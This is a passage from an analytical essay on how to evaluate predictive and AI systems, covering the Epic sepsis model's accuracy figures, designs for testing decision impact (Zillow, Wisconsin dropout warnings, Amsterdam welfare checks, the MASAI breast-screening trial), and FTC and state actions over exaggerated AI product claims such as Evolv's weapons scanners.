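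The choice of patients affected the AUROC even more than the choice of sepsis definition did. About 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and hardly any of those patients had sepsis. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the AUROC under Sepsis-3 was 0.75, compared with 0.89 overall. The lower figure is more relevant to a hospital that wants alerts on its wards.

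The evidence that version 2 works before clinicians suspect sepsis is good, but less uniform than Dutta and colleagues' summary implies. They write that performance did not significantly degrade when they counted only predictions made before clinicians recognised sepsis. Their results for blood cultures and antibiotics under Sepsis-3 support this, but when they counted only predictions made before the first lactate test, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Another measure, which reflects how many alerts are correct, improved, so the restriction may have changed the mix of patients as well as the timing.

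Even Epic's own figures vary between publications. Dutta and colleagues give the company's AUROC for version 2 as 0.84 to 0.88, slightly higher than the range Epic's staff gave the other team. They also report that Epic found a PPV of 0.14 to 0.20 at 60% sensitivity, which means at least four in five alerts would be false. Customers who looked at the PPV as well as the AUROC could have known this before they switched the model on.

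### Counting patients or predictions

The lowest PPVs in the four-system study come from counting each prediction separately. Suppose a patient's score is above the threshold from noon until she develops sepsis at midnight. The model makes a prediction every 15 minutes, or 48 in total. If sepsis must follow within four hours for a prediction to count as correct, the 16 predictions after 8 p.m. are correct and the 32 earlier ones are false alerts. A doctor might well consider all 48 one useful warning.

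Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) explain in the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* why counting by patient can err in the other direction. For patients with sepsis, they took the highest score from the eight hours before onset, which ignores any false alarms from earlier days. Most of the other patients went home within hours, so they had little time to trigger a false alarm.

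They compared the two methods on 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals around Boston. The hospitals had not retrained version 2 on their own records.

| | By patient | By prediction |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| PPV | 14.5% | 4% |
| False alerts for each correct one | 6 | 24 |

The AUROC of 0.62 is far below the 0.75 to 0.86 that Wong, Currey and colleagues found for single predictions over four hours. The lack of local training may explain some of the difference. Tuttle and colleagues also calculated the AUROC separately for each hour of a stay and averaged the results. Their method therefore excludes any gain in AUROC from predicting higher risk soon after arrival, when, as any doctor knows, sepsis is most common.

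Hospitals often silence a patient's alerts for some hours after staff dismiss one, and Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend this to reduce the burden of alerts. In the Boston data, silencing alerts for eight hours lowered the prediction-level AUROC to 0.53, which is barely better than chance. If staff dismiss an early false alarm, the system could silence a later alert that matters. The result comes from a simulation at one health system, but a hospital that plans to silence alerts should include the silencing in its own test.

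### Other Epic tools

Epic's tools also predict outcomes other than sepsis. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) covers 22 studies of seven tools, published up to August 2025. Its sepsis figures are for version 1.

| What the tool predicts | Studies | AUROC in outside tests (95% interval) | Epic's figure |
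|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 7 | 0.79 (0.77–0.80) | 0.80 (0.75–0.84) |
| Death in intensive care | 1 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Unplanned readmission | 5 | 0.70 (0.68–0.73) | 0.73 (0.73–0.74) |
| Sepsis, version 1 | 3 | 0.65 (0.61–0.70) | 0.76–0.83 |
| Death within about a year | 3 | 0.76 (0.67–0.83) | 0.89 (0.89–0.90) |
| Missed appointments | 2 | 0.62 (0.54–0.68) | 0.77 |
| Need for a bed after an emergency visit | 1 | 0.84 | None given |

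Patel and colleagues conclude that the tools for sepsis, readmission and end-of-life care performed worse than Epic reported. The tool for missed appointments also scored 0.15 below Epic's figure, but they could not compare intervals because Epic had not published one for it. The deterioration tool matched Epic's figure, as did the intensive care tool in its only outside test.

The case against the readmission tool is the weakest. One of its five studies covered 467 patients on antibiotics at home and found an AUROC of only 0.51, and another covered only cancer patients. Among ordinary inpatients at three Duke University hospitals, the AUROC was 0.72 to 0.76, which is about what Epic claimed. The end-of-life tool did worse than claimed even in its best outside test, with an AUROC of 0.82 among more than 215,000 older adults.

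The average AUROC of 0.65 for sepsis comes from three studies. Two used overlapping periods at Michigan, so some patients were probably counted twice. The third covered nine hospitals, where the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, all below Epic's range. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. The average is therefore a poor guide to how the model would do at any particular hospital.

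Both the deterioration tool and version 2 of the sepsis model can match their vendor's figures and still raise mostly false alerts. In the largest study of the deterioration tool, at a threshold of 41, it caught half of the patients who got worse, and 6% of its alerts were correct. At a threshold of 54, it caught 24% of those patients, and 14% of its alerts were correct.

Patel and colleagues advise hospitals to run a tool silently on their own patients before using it. From the silent run, a hospital can calculate an AUROC and, with its intended threshold and silencing rule, count how many alerts each ward would get per day and how many would be correct.

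## Testing whether using the system improves decisions

A silent run shows a hospital how many alerts would be correct, but not whether patients would do better if doctors saw them. Patients benefit only if doctors learn something new from the alerts, the doctors change what they do, and the change helps.

Acting on accurate predictions can do harm. *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* uses unemployment to show how seemingly accurate predictions of high risk can be self-fulfilling. Suppose a job centre predicts which clients will still be out of work in a year and gives its training places to the others. Some of the people it turns away stay unemployed because they weren't trained, so the predictions come true and those clients are worse off. A good warning system, on the other hand, can appear inaccurate because it helped people. If a school helps every student it expects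 to drop out, and they all graduate, every warning looks like a false alarm.

Measuring the effect requires comparing what happens with the system and without it. Four designs are available.

| Design | How it works | When it is feasible | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | Assign people, or whole schools or wards, by lot to decisions made with or without the system | Before general use, with many cases and an outcome that appears fairly soon | Slow and expensive |
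| Staged introduction | Start at a few sites in random order, and compare them with sites still waiting | When an organisation wants the system everywhere but can't install it all at once | The comparison ends when the last site joins |
| Comparison around a cut-off | Compare people just above and just below the score that triggers action | When a system already runs with a fixed cut-off | Shows the effect only near the cut-off |
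| Pilot with a stopping rule | Use the system on a limited number of real cases, having written down which results would end it | Almost always | Can't show an effect without a comparison group |

Random assignment works because, apart from the system, the groups then differ only by chance. It is harder to arrange when people compete for the same thing. On a national waiting list for livers, for example, a new formula that moves one patient up moves another down, so it also affects the comparison group.

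### Zillow's house purchases

These designs are useful even to a business that can look at its profits, because it may have made thousands of bad decisions by the time the losses appear. Zillow, an American property website, bought houses through a service called Zillow Offers and resold them, so it had to forecast what each house would sell for. Forecasts that are right on average can still lose money, because owners choose whether to accept an offer and are more likely to accept one that is too high.

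Suppose a company makes offers on 300 houses, each worth $300,000. A third of its estimates are $20,000 too high, a third are correct and a third are $20,000 too low. The owners know roughly what their houses are worth.

| Offer | Offers made | Owners who accept | Houses bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| $320,000 | 100 | 80% | 80 |
| $300,000 | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| $280,000 | 100 | 20% | 20 |

The average offer is right, but the company pays an average of $308,000 for the 150 houses it buys. If $\varepsilon$ is the error in an offer, the average error over all offers, $E[\varepsilon]$, is zero. The average overpayment is $E[\varepsilon \mid \text{accepted}]$, which is positive whenever owners are more likely to accept higher offers, an effect economists call adverse selection.

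If the company cuts every offer by $8,000, and each $1,000 cut lowers the share of owners who accept by 1.5 percentage points, as in the table, it buys 114 houses and still overpays by about $2,500 on each. Halving the errors in the original estimates would reduce the overpayment from $8,000 to $2,000. Testing the estimates on all 300 houses would not reveal the overpayment, because the average error is zero.

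Zillow's actual losses were much larger. In the third quarter of 2021 it bought 9,680 houses and sold 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). On 2 November, Zillow (2021) announced that it would close the service and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It wrote down the value of its houses by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. The write-down equals about $31,000 for each house bought that quarter. The division that included the service lost $422 million before tax in the quarter, and Zillow expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the next.

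Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the end of the company's home-buying business on unpredictability in house prices that "far exceeds what we anticipated". In a letter to shareholders, the company added that reaching a profitable scale would take too much capital (quoted in ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*). About two weeks earlier, it had paused new offers and blamed a labour shortage (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2021).

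Zillow's announcement did not mention adverse selection. Zillow's explanation is plausible, because house prices moved unusually fast during the pandemic, and a buyer loses money in a cooling market even if owners accept offers at random. The published figures aren't enough to determine how much each cause contributed. Zillow could have investigated by comparing its forecast errors for the houses it bought with its errors for houses whose owners refused its offer and soon sold to someone else. Equal overestimates for both groups would suggest that the market was the cause, while larger overestimates for the houses it bought would suggest selection.

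### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Wisconsin's education department ran its Dropout Early Warning System from 2012 to 2023, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). The system used more than 40 facts about each student to predict the chance of finishing high school on time, and labelled the student low, moderate or high risk. A school has to wait years to learn whether a warning helped a student graduate.

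*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) examined the accuracy of the predictions separately from their effect. The accuracy was good, with an AUROC of 0.80. Among roughly 215,000 students, nearly 97% of those labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83% at moderate risk and fewer than 70% at high risk.

To measure the effect, the researchers used the cut-off between labels. The system added a small margin, usually about 0.03, to each student's predicted chance of graduating and assigned the high-risk label if the total was below 0.785. A student at 0.784 and one at 0.786 are practically identical, but the department advised schools to help the first one sooner. If $u$ is the adjusted score and $Y$ is 1 for a student who graduates on time and 0 for one who doesn't, the effect of the label is

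$$\tau = E\left[\,Y(\text{high}) - Y(\text{moderate}) \mid u = 0.785\,\right].$$

The high-risk label raised the chance of graduating by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6), and the moderate label, compared with the low one, raised it by an estimated 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). A five-point effect would be large, about the difference between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But the data are compatible with no effect, even though the analysis covered only districts that logged in to see the scores.

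The estimate would also miss any help that schools gave equally to students on both sides of the cut-off, and it wouldn't apply to students with much lower scores. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* notes that the department never prescribed what schools should do about a score and didn't systematically record what they did. So even a clearly positive result would not have shown which kind of help to repeat.

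Perdomo and colleagues also describe a randomised trial of early warning systems in 73 schools with about 38,000 students. After a year, schools with a system had slightly less chronic absence, but no fewer suspensions or low grade averages. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) cites the same trial as evidence of fewer failed courses. A year was too short to measure graduation.

The researchers then asked whether Wisconsin needed predictions about individual students. They trained one model on all the data and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as size and local income. Of the 11% of students with the lowest scores under the full model, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of the lowest-scoring 11% under the school-based model. If some form of help raised the chance of graduating by five percentage points for anyone not already almost certain to graduate,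 giving it to either group would produce about 360 extra graduates from a year group of about 65,000. The full model's greater accuracy would therefore produce no additional graduates.

This argument assumes that help works equally well for both groups, which nobody has tested. A school-based list overlooks struggling students at good schools, but it can justify smaller classes or better facilities, which a school can't give to one student at a time. It would also avoid a racial disparity in the individual scores. Among students with a true 80% chance of graduating, White students scored about 0.35 and non-White students about 0.6, so a school working up from the lowest scores would have reached the White students first.

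Perdomo and colleagues warn against applying their result to places with a very different population, such as New York City. The result depends on how segregated Wisconsin is. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of its dropouts.

### Amsterdam's welfare checks

Amsterdam tested Smart Check, a system for choosing which welfare applications to investigate, on a limited number of real cases before deciding whether to adopt it. The city began designing the system in 2019, when caseworkers made these choices. Investigators can demand bank records and visit homes unannounced, and payments may be delayed during an investigation. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing, so a system that chose better could have helped both the applicants and the city.

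Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, describes a careful project. The developers trained a model on 3,400 past investigations, using 15 facts about each applicant and leaving out gender, nationality and age. They chose a model whose reasoning people can inspect, and they consulted outside experts. They also measured the caseworkers' own bias, which organisations rarely do before introducing an algorithm.

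The city defined fairness as wrongly flagging the same share of people in each group. The first model wrongly flagged applicants with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. The developers corrected this by changing how much weight each past case had in training, and the city began a pilot in 2023. The table shows which group was wrongly flagged more often at each stage.

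| | Caseworkers | First model | Reweighted model, before the pilot | Reweighted model, in the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Dutch | Non-Dutch | About equal | Dutch |
| Gender | Women | Men | Men | Women |

The model also flagged more applications than caseworkers had, although the aim was to flag fewer, and it was no better at finding those that needed investigation. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* suggests that the threshold was too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. Raising the threshold would have been easy, but it would not have explained why the bias had reversed.

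In the pilot of nearly 1,600 applications, women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, but chance may be part of the explanation. If half of the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, it flagged about 80 men and 98 women in error. A gap at least that large would arise about one time in six even if the model's underlying error rate were the same for both sexes. The city could have measured the bias much more reliably with several thousand applications, but it would have had to use a system it didn't trust on more people.

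The comparison with caseworkers is also uncertain. MIT Technology Review reports that a human reviewed each application alongside the model, while Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers during the pilot. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the city could compare the model only with caseworkers' earlier results, when the applicants may have been different. Sending a random half of the applications to caseworkers would have avoided this problem.

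In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The project's manager had wanted about 12 more months to improve it. The city estimated it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

Stopping was reasonable because the model had missed both of the city's aims, but it did not make the process fair. The city returned to caseworkers who, by its own analysis, were biased against women and Dutch nationals, much like the model in the pilot. It has postponed a promised report on their biases several times. A council of welfare recipients and advocates had opposed the project from the start, arguing that it was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, though one member agreed that the old process discriminated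 too.

### Breast screening in Sweden

The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) had a large, randomly chosen comparison group, which Amsterdam's pilot lacked. In ordinary Swedish screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. For one group in the trial, software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, who still made the decision.

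*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results. The main outcome was interval cancers, which are cancers not detected at screening but diagnosed before the next round or within two years. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the size of each group. The numbers of cancers found at screening are calculated here from the other figures.

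| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers without raising more false alarms. It also cut the work of reading mammograms by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The reduction matters because breast radiologists are scarce.

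The evidence on missed cancers is less striking than some coverage implied. Femtech Insider's *ScreenPoint Medical's Breast AI Reduced Interval Cancers by 12% in Landmark Trial* repeats the software company's preferred figure, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers designed the trial to show that AI support was not much worse than screening without it, which they had defined as at most 20% more interval cancers. The result narrowly met that limit. For a screening service short of radiologists, similar safety with far less reading is a good reason to use the software.

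The 76 extra cancers found at screening are harder to interpret. Because the researchers assigned women at random, about the same number in each group should have had cancer. Yet doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other, counting those found at screening and afterwards. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have been diagnosed within two years without AI. Finding them early may spare some women harsher treatment or save their lives, but other women may have had a cancer that would never have harmed them. Lund University reports that most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes, which is encouraging but doesn't show how many would have caused harm. Data on later screening rounds and deaths would be more informative.

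Breast screening is unusually well suited to a trial because it examines huge numbers of women and many missed cancers become apparent within two years, regardless of the software's score. Even so, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, MASAI was the only randomised trial of AI-supported screening to have reported results, so other countries may want to repeat it with their own radiologists and software.

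### The case against predictive optimisation

Few systems that make predictions about people have had a test like MASAI. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, argue that many should not be in use at all. By "predictive optimisation" they mean using machine learning to predict a person's future and deciding how to treat that person on the basis of the prediction. They found 47 examples in 387 reports, articles and web pages, and examined eight closely, including Impact Pro and tools for bail, hiring and college dropout. They identify seven recurring flaws:

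- A good prediction can lead to a bad decision. Setting a higher bail because of a defendant's risk score, for example, can make reoffending more likely.
- The target variable may not match the purpose, as when Impact Pro used cost for health need.
- The people scored may differ from those in the training data. Some courts used a bail tool where violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in its training data.
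- Social outcomes may be too unpredictable for any model.
- Performance differs between groups, and adjusting the algorithm does not remove the inequality behind the difference.
- People need a way to contest decisions, and providing one uses up much of the time that automation saves.
- People respond to the score. A proposed formula for allocating kidneys by expected years of life would have given patients a reason to neglect their kidneys while young.

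Wang and colleagues conclude that such a system is illegitimate by default unless its developer shows how it avoids these flaws. They word this differently in the version published in 2024, where they argue that predictive optimisation fails on its own terms because the flaws undermine the accuracy, fairness and efficiency its sellers promise. In *AI cannot predict the future*, a post about the paper, they offer 27 questions that campaigners and developers can ask about a system.

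Some of the flaws are less permanent than the paper suggests. It cites version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model to show that an outcome can be unpredictable, but version 2 has since done better on the same patients. Wisconsin's system predicted graduation fairly well.

The usual reply is that people make these decisions badly too. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked about Amsterdam, "Why do we hold AI systems to a higher standard than human agents?" Several of the seven flaws apply to people as well. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine three defendants with identical records, one remorseful, one wrongly arrested and one eager to offend again, whom a risk tool would score the same. A judge can talk to them, but that helps only if judges can tell real remorse from feigned remorse. An organisation has to measure whether they can before relying on their judgment.

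The reply is convincing when somebody has compared people with and without the system on similar cases. MASAI did this, and the two radiologists working without AI missed about a quarter of the cancers that came to light. The software looked for a disease that was already present, and a doctor made the decision, so it falls outside Wang and colleagues' definition and MASAI doesn't refute them. But the same kind of evidence could justify a system that meets their definition.

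In Amsterdam, the critics were right about the system, and Chen was right that caseworkers were biased too. That bias would have been a reason to adopt a model that reduced it, but the model in the pilot had similar biases and flagged more people. In Wisconsin, the state could have relied on human judgement or directed help by school instead of using individual scores. The case for the scores is weaker when they are compared with the simpler school-based rule than with human judgement.

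How strictly to apply the default against such systems should depend on how much harm a mistake does and whether people can refuse. An unnecessary offer of tutoring wastes a few hours, but an unnecessary welfare investigation can leave someone without money for food, and welfare applicants can't go to another city hall. In cases like the welfare one, it is fair to make the developer prove the benefit first. An organisation can make that proof easier by recording its staff's decisions and errors for several months before it buys a system, so that a later trial can test whether the system improves on them.

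## Holding sellers to their claims by law and contract

A buyer who tests a product pays for the test, and may already have signed a multi-year contract. American law puts some of the burden on the seller. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices, and the FTC enforces it by requiring companies to have a reasonable basis for any objective claim before they publish it (Arnold & Porter, *How Brands Can Build FTC Compliance Into AI Marketing Campaigns*, 2026). An objective claim is one that evidence could show to be true or false, such as "detects 98% of knives" but not "the future of school safety."

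The FTC has long decided how much evidence a company needs for a claim by weighing the type of product, the type of claim, the benefit if the claim is true, the harm if it is false, the cost of getting evidence, and the amount of evidence experts would expect. A seller who advertises a particular kind of support, such as an independent test, must have at least that support.

The rule is much older than AI, and the FTC applies it to AI products just as it does to vitamins or cars. It also protects organisations that buy these products. Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, notes that many of the FTC's latest cases over AI claims involve sales to other businesses, and that the same standards apply however sophisticated the buyer is.

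### Evolv's weapons scanner

Evolv Technologies, a Massachusetts company, makes a walk-through scanner called Evolv Express. The scanner uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to sense the size, shape and composition of objects people carry. According to the FTC, more than 800 schools in 40 states had the scanners by November 2024, and school systems made up half of Evolv's business.

The FTC accused Evolv of telling buyers its scanner would detect all weapons and ignore harmless items left in pockets or bags. Evolv also said the scanner was faster and more accurate than metal detectors and would cut labour costs by 70%. The labour claim matters because staff can cost far more than the machines. The Granite School District in Utah pays $280,000 for a four-year lease and $250,000 a year for security staff to run the scanners, according to KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company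 used in Utah schools*, so staff account for 78% of the four-year total.

In October 2022 a student in New York State was stabbed with a seven-inch knife that had reportedly passed through an Evolv scanner. School officials then raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false alarm rate doubled to 50%. This almost certainly means half of the people scanned. If it meant half of the alerts, the school would have been finding as many weapons as harmless items such as laptops and binders. In a school of 1,000 students, staff would have had to check about 500 bags every morning, which leaves little of the promised saving in labour.

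Evolv could truthfully have advertised good detection at one setting or few false alarms at another, but the FTC alleged that it deceptively promised both at once. In 2023 Evolv introduced an even more sensitive setting to find more knives, but warned that the scanner would still miss some, raise more false alarms and perhaps need more staff. It also advised schools to add conveyor belts so that students could set harmless items aside, much as they would at an ordinary metal detector.

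The FTC's second accusation concerned a test report from the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security, a centre Evolv had called "fully independent". *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) reports the complaint's allegations that Evolv helped design the experiment, worked with the centre to remove negative findings from the report, and sponsored lunches at its conferences. If so, a school that asked who measured the scanner's performance would have got a misleading answer.

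### Counts from a subway and from schools

New York City tried Evolv's scanners at 20 subway stations for 30 days in the summer of 2024. Police scanned 2,749 people and found 12 knives and no guns, with 118 false alarms, according to ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns*. Police would not say whether the knives were illegal or just pocket knives that riders may carry, so it is possible that none of the 130 alerts found a banned weapon.

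The pilot gives a useful estimate of the false alarm rate: 4.3% of scans, or about 43,000 false alarms per million riders scanned. It gives almost no information about how often the scanners miss guns. If one rider in 10,000 carried a gun, there would be a 76% chance that none of the 2,749 people scanned had one, so even a perfect scanner would probably have found no guns.

Cera and Koppelman published seven months of counts from schools in Dorchester County, Maryland, in *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action*. The county had released the counts in response to a freedom of information request.

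| | New York subway | Dorchester County schools |
|---|---|---|
| Scans | 2,749 | 145,460 |
| Alerts | 130 | 33,515 |
| Alerts per 100 scans | 4.7 | 23.0 |
| Weapons found | 12 knives | 123 |
| Alerts per weapon found | 11 | 272 |

The same product raised about five times as many alerts per scan in the schools as in the subway. Students carry more laptops and binders than subway riders do, and the settings may have differed, so a school could not have predicted its workload from the subway results. Whether 272 alerts per weapon is too many depends on how long each check takes and what the weapons were. Administrators in Dorchester County struggled with the false alarms but kept the system.

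Many other schools were satisfied. Cera and Koppelman report that districts in Ohio, Alabama, Kentucky and New Mexico stood by their scanners after the settlement, and that a Virginia pilot saw 71% fewer weapons-related incidents. Their article discloses that an investment fund affiliated with their publisher held Evolv shares, but the school officials they quote by name had no obvious reason to flatter the company. The favourable numbers are harder to interpret, because finding fewer weapons can mean that students stopped bringing them or that the scanner missed them, and a comparison with the previous year cannot show which happened. In Rockford, Illinois, where a district spent more than $2.5 million on scanners for five high schools, the scanners found five knives and repeatedly alerted on laptops, according to data reported by NBC Chicago.

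### The settlement and the right to cancel

Evolv settled in November 2024 without admitting or denying the allegations, and a court entered the agreed order on 5 December. The FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) contains its terms. Evolv may make claims about detection, false alarms, speed, labour costs or AI only if it holds "competent and reliable evidence" when it makes them. The order defines this as tests or other evidence that qualified people have produced and evaluated objectively, using methods their profession generally accepts as accurate. The evidence must also be sufficient given everything else known on the subject, so Evolv can't rely on one favourable study and ignore the rest. The order also covers claims made through a product's name.

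Evolv paid nothing under the settlement. SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry* (2024) reports that the company disagreed with the allegations and said it was pleased that the FTC "did not challenge the fundamental effectiveness of our technology". That describes the settlement fairly, but the FTC accused Evolv of lacking support for particular claims, and a scanner can be useful without performing as advertised.

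The order also let some schools cancel contracts they had signed between April 2022 and June 2023. It excluded schools that had first run a pilot of at least 30 days, bought 15 or more scanners, or added more scanners after using the first ones for over 45 days. Presumably the excluded schools had more chance to discover the product's limits. Evolv estimated that the schools that could cancel provided about 4% of its recurring revenue.

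Two commissioners who supported the complaint disagreed about this part of the order. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which the FTC used against Evolv, allows injunctions but not refunds. Holyoak (2024), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, argued that a new right to cancel rewrites a contract and works like a refund, since Evolv could otherwise have collected the remaining fees. Another section of the Act expressly allows the FTC to seek changes to contracts, and Congress left that power out of 13(b). She argued that if the FTC could cancel Evolv's contracts by injunction, it could also cancel a service contract that a car buyer was deceived into purchasing, and she doubted that the Supreme Court would accept so broad a power.

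Ferguson, who has since become the FTC's chairman, thought the provision was lawful but "on the very edge" of the FTC's authority. He argued that a customer deceived into signing a contract can escape it, so a seller who threatens to enforce it continues the deception. The order stops Evolv from collecting future fees but does not return past payments, whereas traditional rescission would restore both sides to their positions before the contract.

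Ferguson's distinction between past and future payments seems reasonable, but Holyoak is right that it leaves the FTC with a remedy courts might reject in a contested case. Whoever is right, the case shows why buyers benefit from having a right to cancel in the contract. The schools' contracts had none, and some schools gained one only through an FTC settlement more than two years after the first of those contracts.

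### Other kinds of claim

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". It offered to draft legal documents and claimed it could check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations. The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its output was as good as a human lawyer's and employed no lawyers to check it. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to warn past subscribers about the service's limits. The FTC's order, which became final in January 2025, bars the company from claiming to match a human professional unless it has evidence. DoNotPay could have tested its output fairly simply by having lawyers grade a mixture of documents without knowing which ones the software wrote.

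Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals a tool that used generative AI to summarise patients' records. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000, meaning that the tool would hardly ever invent something dangerous. The Texas attorney general concluded that the figure was probably inaccurate and announced a settlement in September 2024. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but agreed that if it advertised such figures, it would either explain how it defined and calculated them or have an independent auditor check them.

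The definition makes a big difference. If the rate is per statement and a summary contains 20 statements, one summary in 5,000 could have a severe error. The claim also needs a great deal of evidence. To be 95% confident that a rate is below 1 in 100,000, a tester who finds no errors at all must have checked $n$ independent cases, where

$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{100{,}000}\right)^n \le 0.05,$$

which gives $n$ of about 300,000. Doctors would have to check each of these against the patient's record. A hospital that sees such a low rate should therefore first ask how many cases people checked and how they would have noticed an error.

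Claims about AI can also deceive investors. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, settled with Delphia, an investment adviser. Delphia had said that it used clients' data, such as their spending and social media activity, to make its AI better at choosing investments. According to the SEC, it had never built anything that did this, so the case did not require a test of accuracy. Delphia paid $225,000 without admitting or denying the findings. Investors can also sue. Evolv's shareholders brought a class action accusing its executives of overstating what the scanners could do.

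A product's name can be a claim too. California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla in 2022 of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", because both systems needed a driver who kept watching the road. Tesla pointed to its written warnings that drivers must stay attentive. In December 2025 the department adopted a judge's finding that the marketing was misleading, and gave Tesla time to correct it or face a 30-day suspension of its licence to sell cars in the state. In February 2026 the department announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, and it did not impose the suspension. Tesla had used the names for years by then, and more than three years had passed since the accusation.

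### The FTC since 2025

In July 2025, President Trump's AI Action Plan directed the FTC to review its earlier AI orders and seek to undo any that "unduly burden AI innovation". In December 2025, the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool. The order had banned Rytr from offering a service for generating customer reviews, because users could publish fake ones. The FTC concluded that its complaint had not shown a violation. According to *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026), the complaint had not alleged that Rytr wrote deceptive material itself or knew that its customers would.

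The decision narrows a seller's liability for what customers do with a tool, but it does not weaken the substantiation rule. Nobody had accused Rytr of exaggerating how well its software worked. DiResta describes several cases over sellers' own claims that the FTC continued or began after the policy changed:

- Three companies sold an advertising service that supposedly targeted people using conversations overheard by their devices. The FTC alleged that it used no voice data at all and consisted of resold email lists. One company agreed to pay $880,000 and the others $25,000 each.
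- Air AI allegedly misled small businesses about the income and growth its AI products would bring. The proposed order includes an $18 million judgment.
- FBA Machine promised income from online shops run with AI software. The settlement imposed a $15.7 million judgment, partly suspended because the defendants could not pay it all.

Growth Cave settled with the FTC in January 2026. It had claimed that its software would "automate nearly 100% of the process" of setting up and running an online course, but users had to upload advertisements and schedule appointments by hand, according to DLA Piper's *FTC resolves another case involving "AI-washing"* (2026).

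Lawyers count these cases differently, so totals are a poor measure of how strict the FTC has become. Fleischaker reports more than a dozen begun in 2025, while DLA Piper counts three filed between April 2025 and February 2026. The type of case is more informative. Most involve promised earnings or features that did not exist, and those claims are easier to prove false than a performance figure. Workado is the clearest recent example of a working product with a misleading accuracy figure, the kind of claim hospitals and schools most often have to judge.

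On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. The FTC argues that users expect these systems to aim for accurate, objective output, so a company may deceive them by designing a system to pursue another, undisclosed objective. Inside Privacy (2026), a law firm's blog, explains that the proposal generally excuses errors caused by the limits of the technology and that prominent disclosure can protect a company. However, DiResta notes that a company could still break the law by misrepresenting how likely errors are, which would cover a claim like Pieces'.

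The proposal also suggests that federal law may override state laws that require such changes to output. It cites Colorado's AI law, which it says could lead developers to alter output to avoid liability for discrimination. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, object that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth". Mondaq's *Truth Isn't A Factory Setting* argues that language models have no natural, accurate state for developers to distort, because any accuracy they have comes from developers' choices.

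The demand for disclosure would be useful for narrow systems. Taken literally, it would apply to a company that trained a score to predict cost and sold it as a measure of health need, unless the company clearly disclosed what the score was trained to predict. But the care-management case also shows the problem with treating a correction for bias as a loss of accuracy. Whether replacing the cost label reduced accuracy depends on what the buyer wanted to predict.

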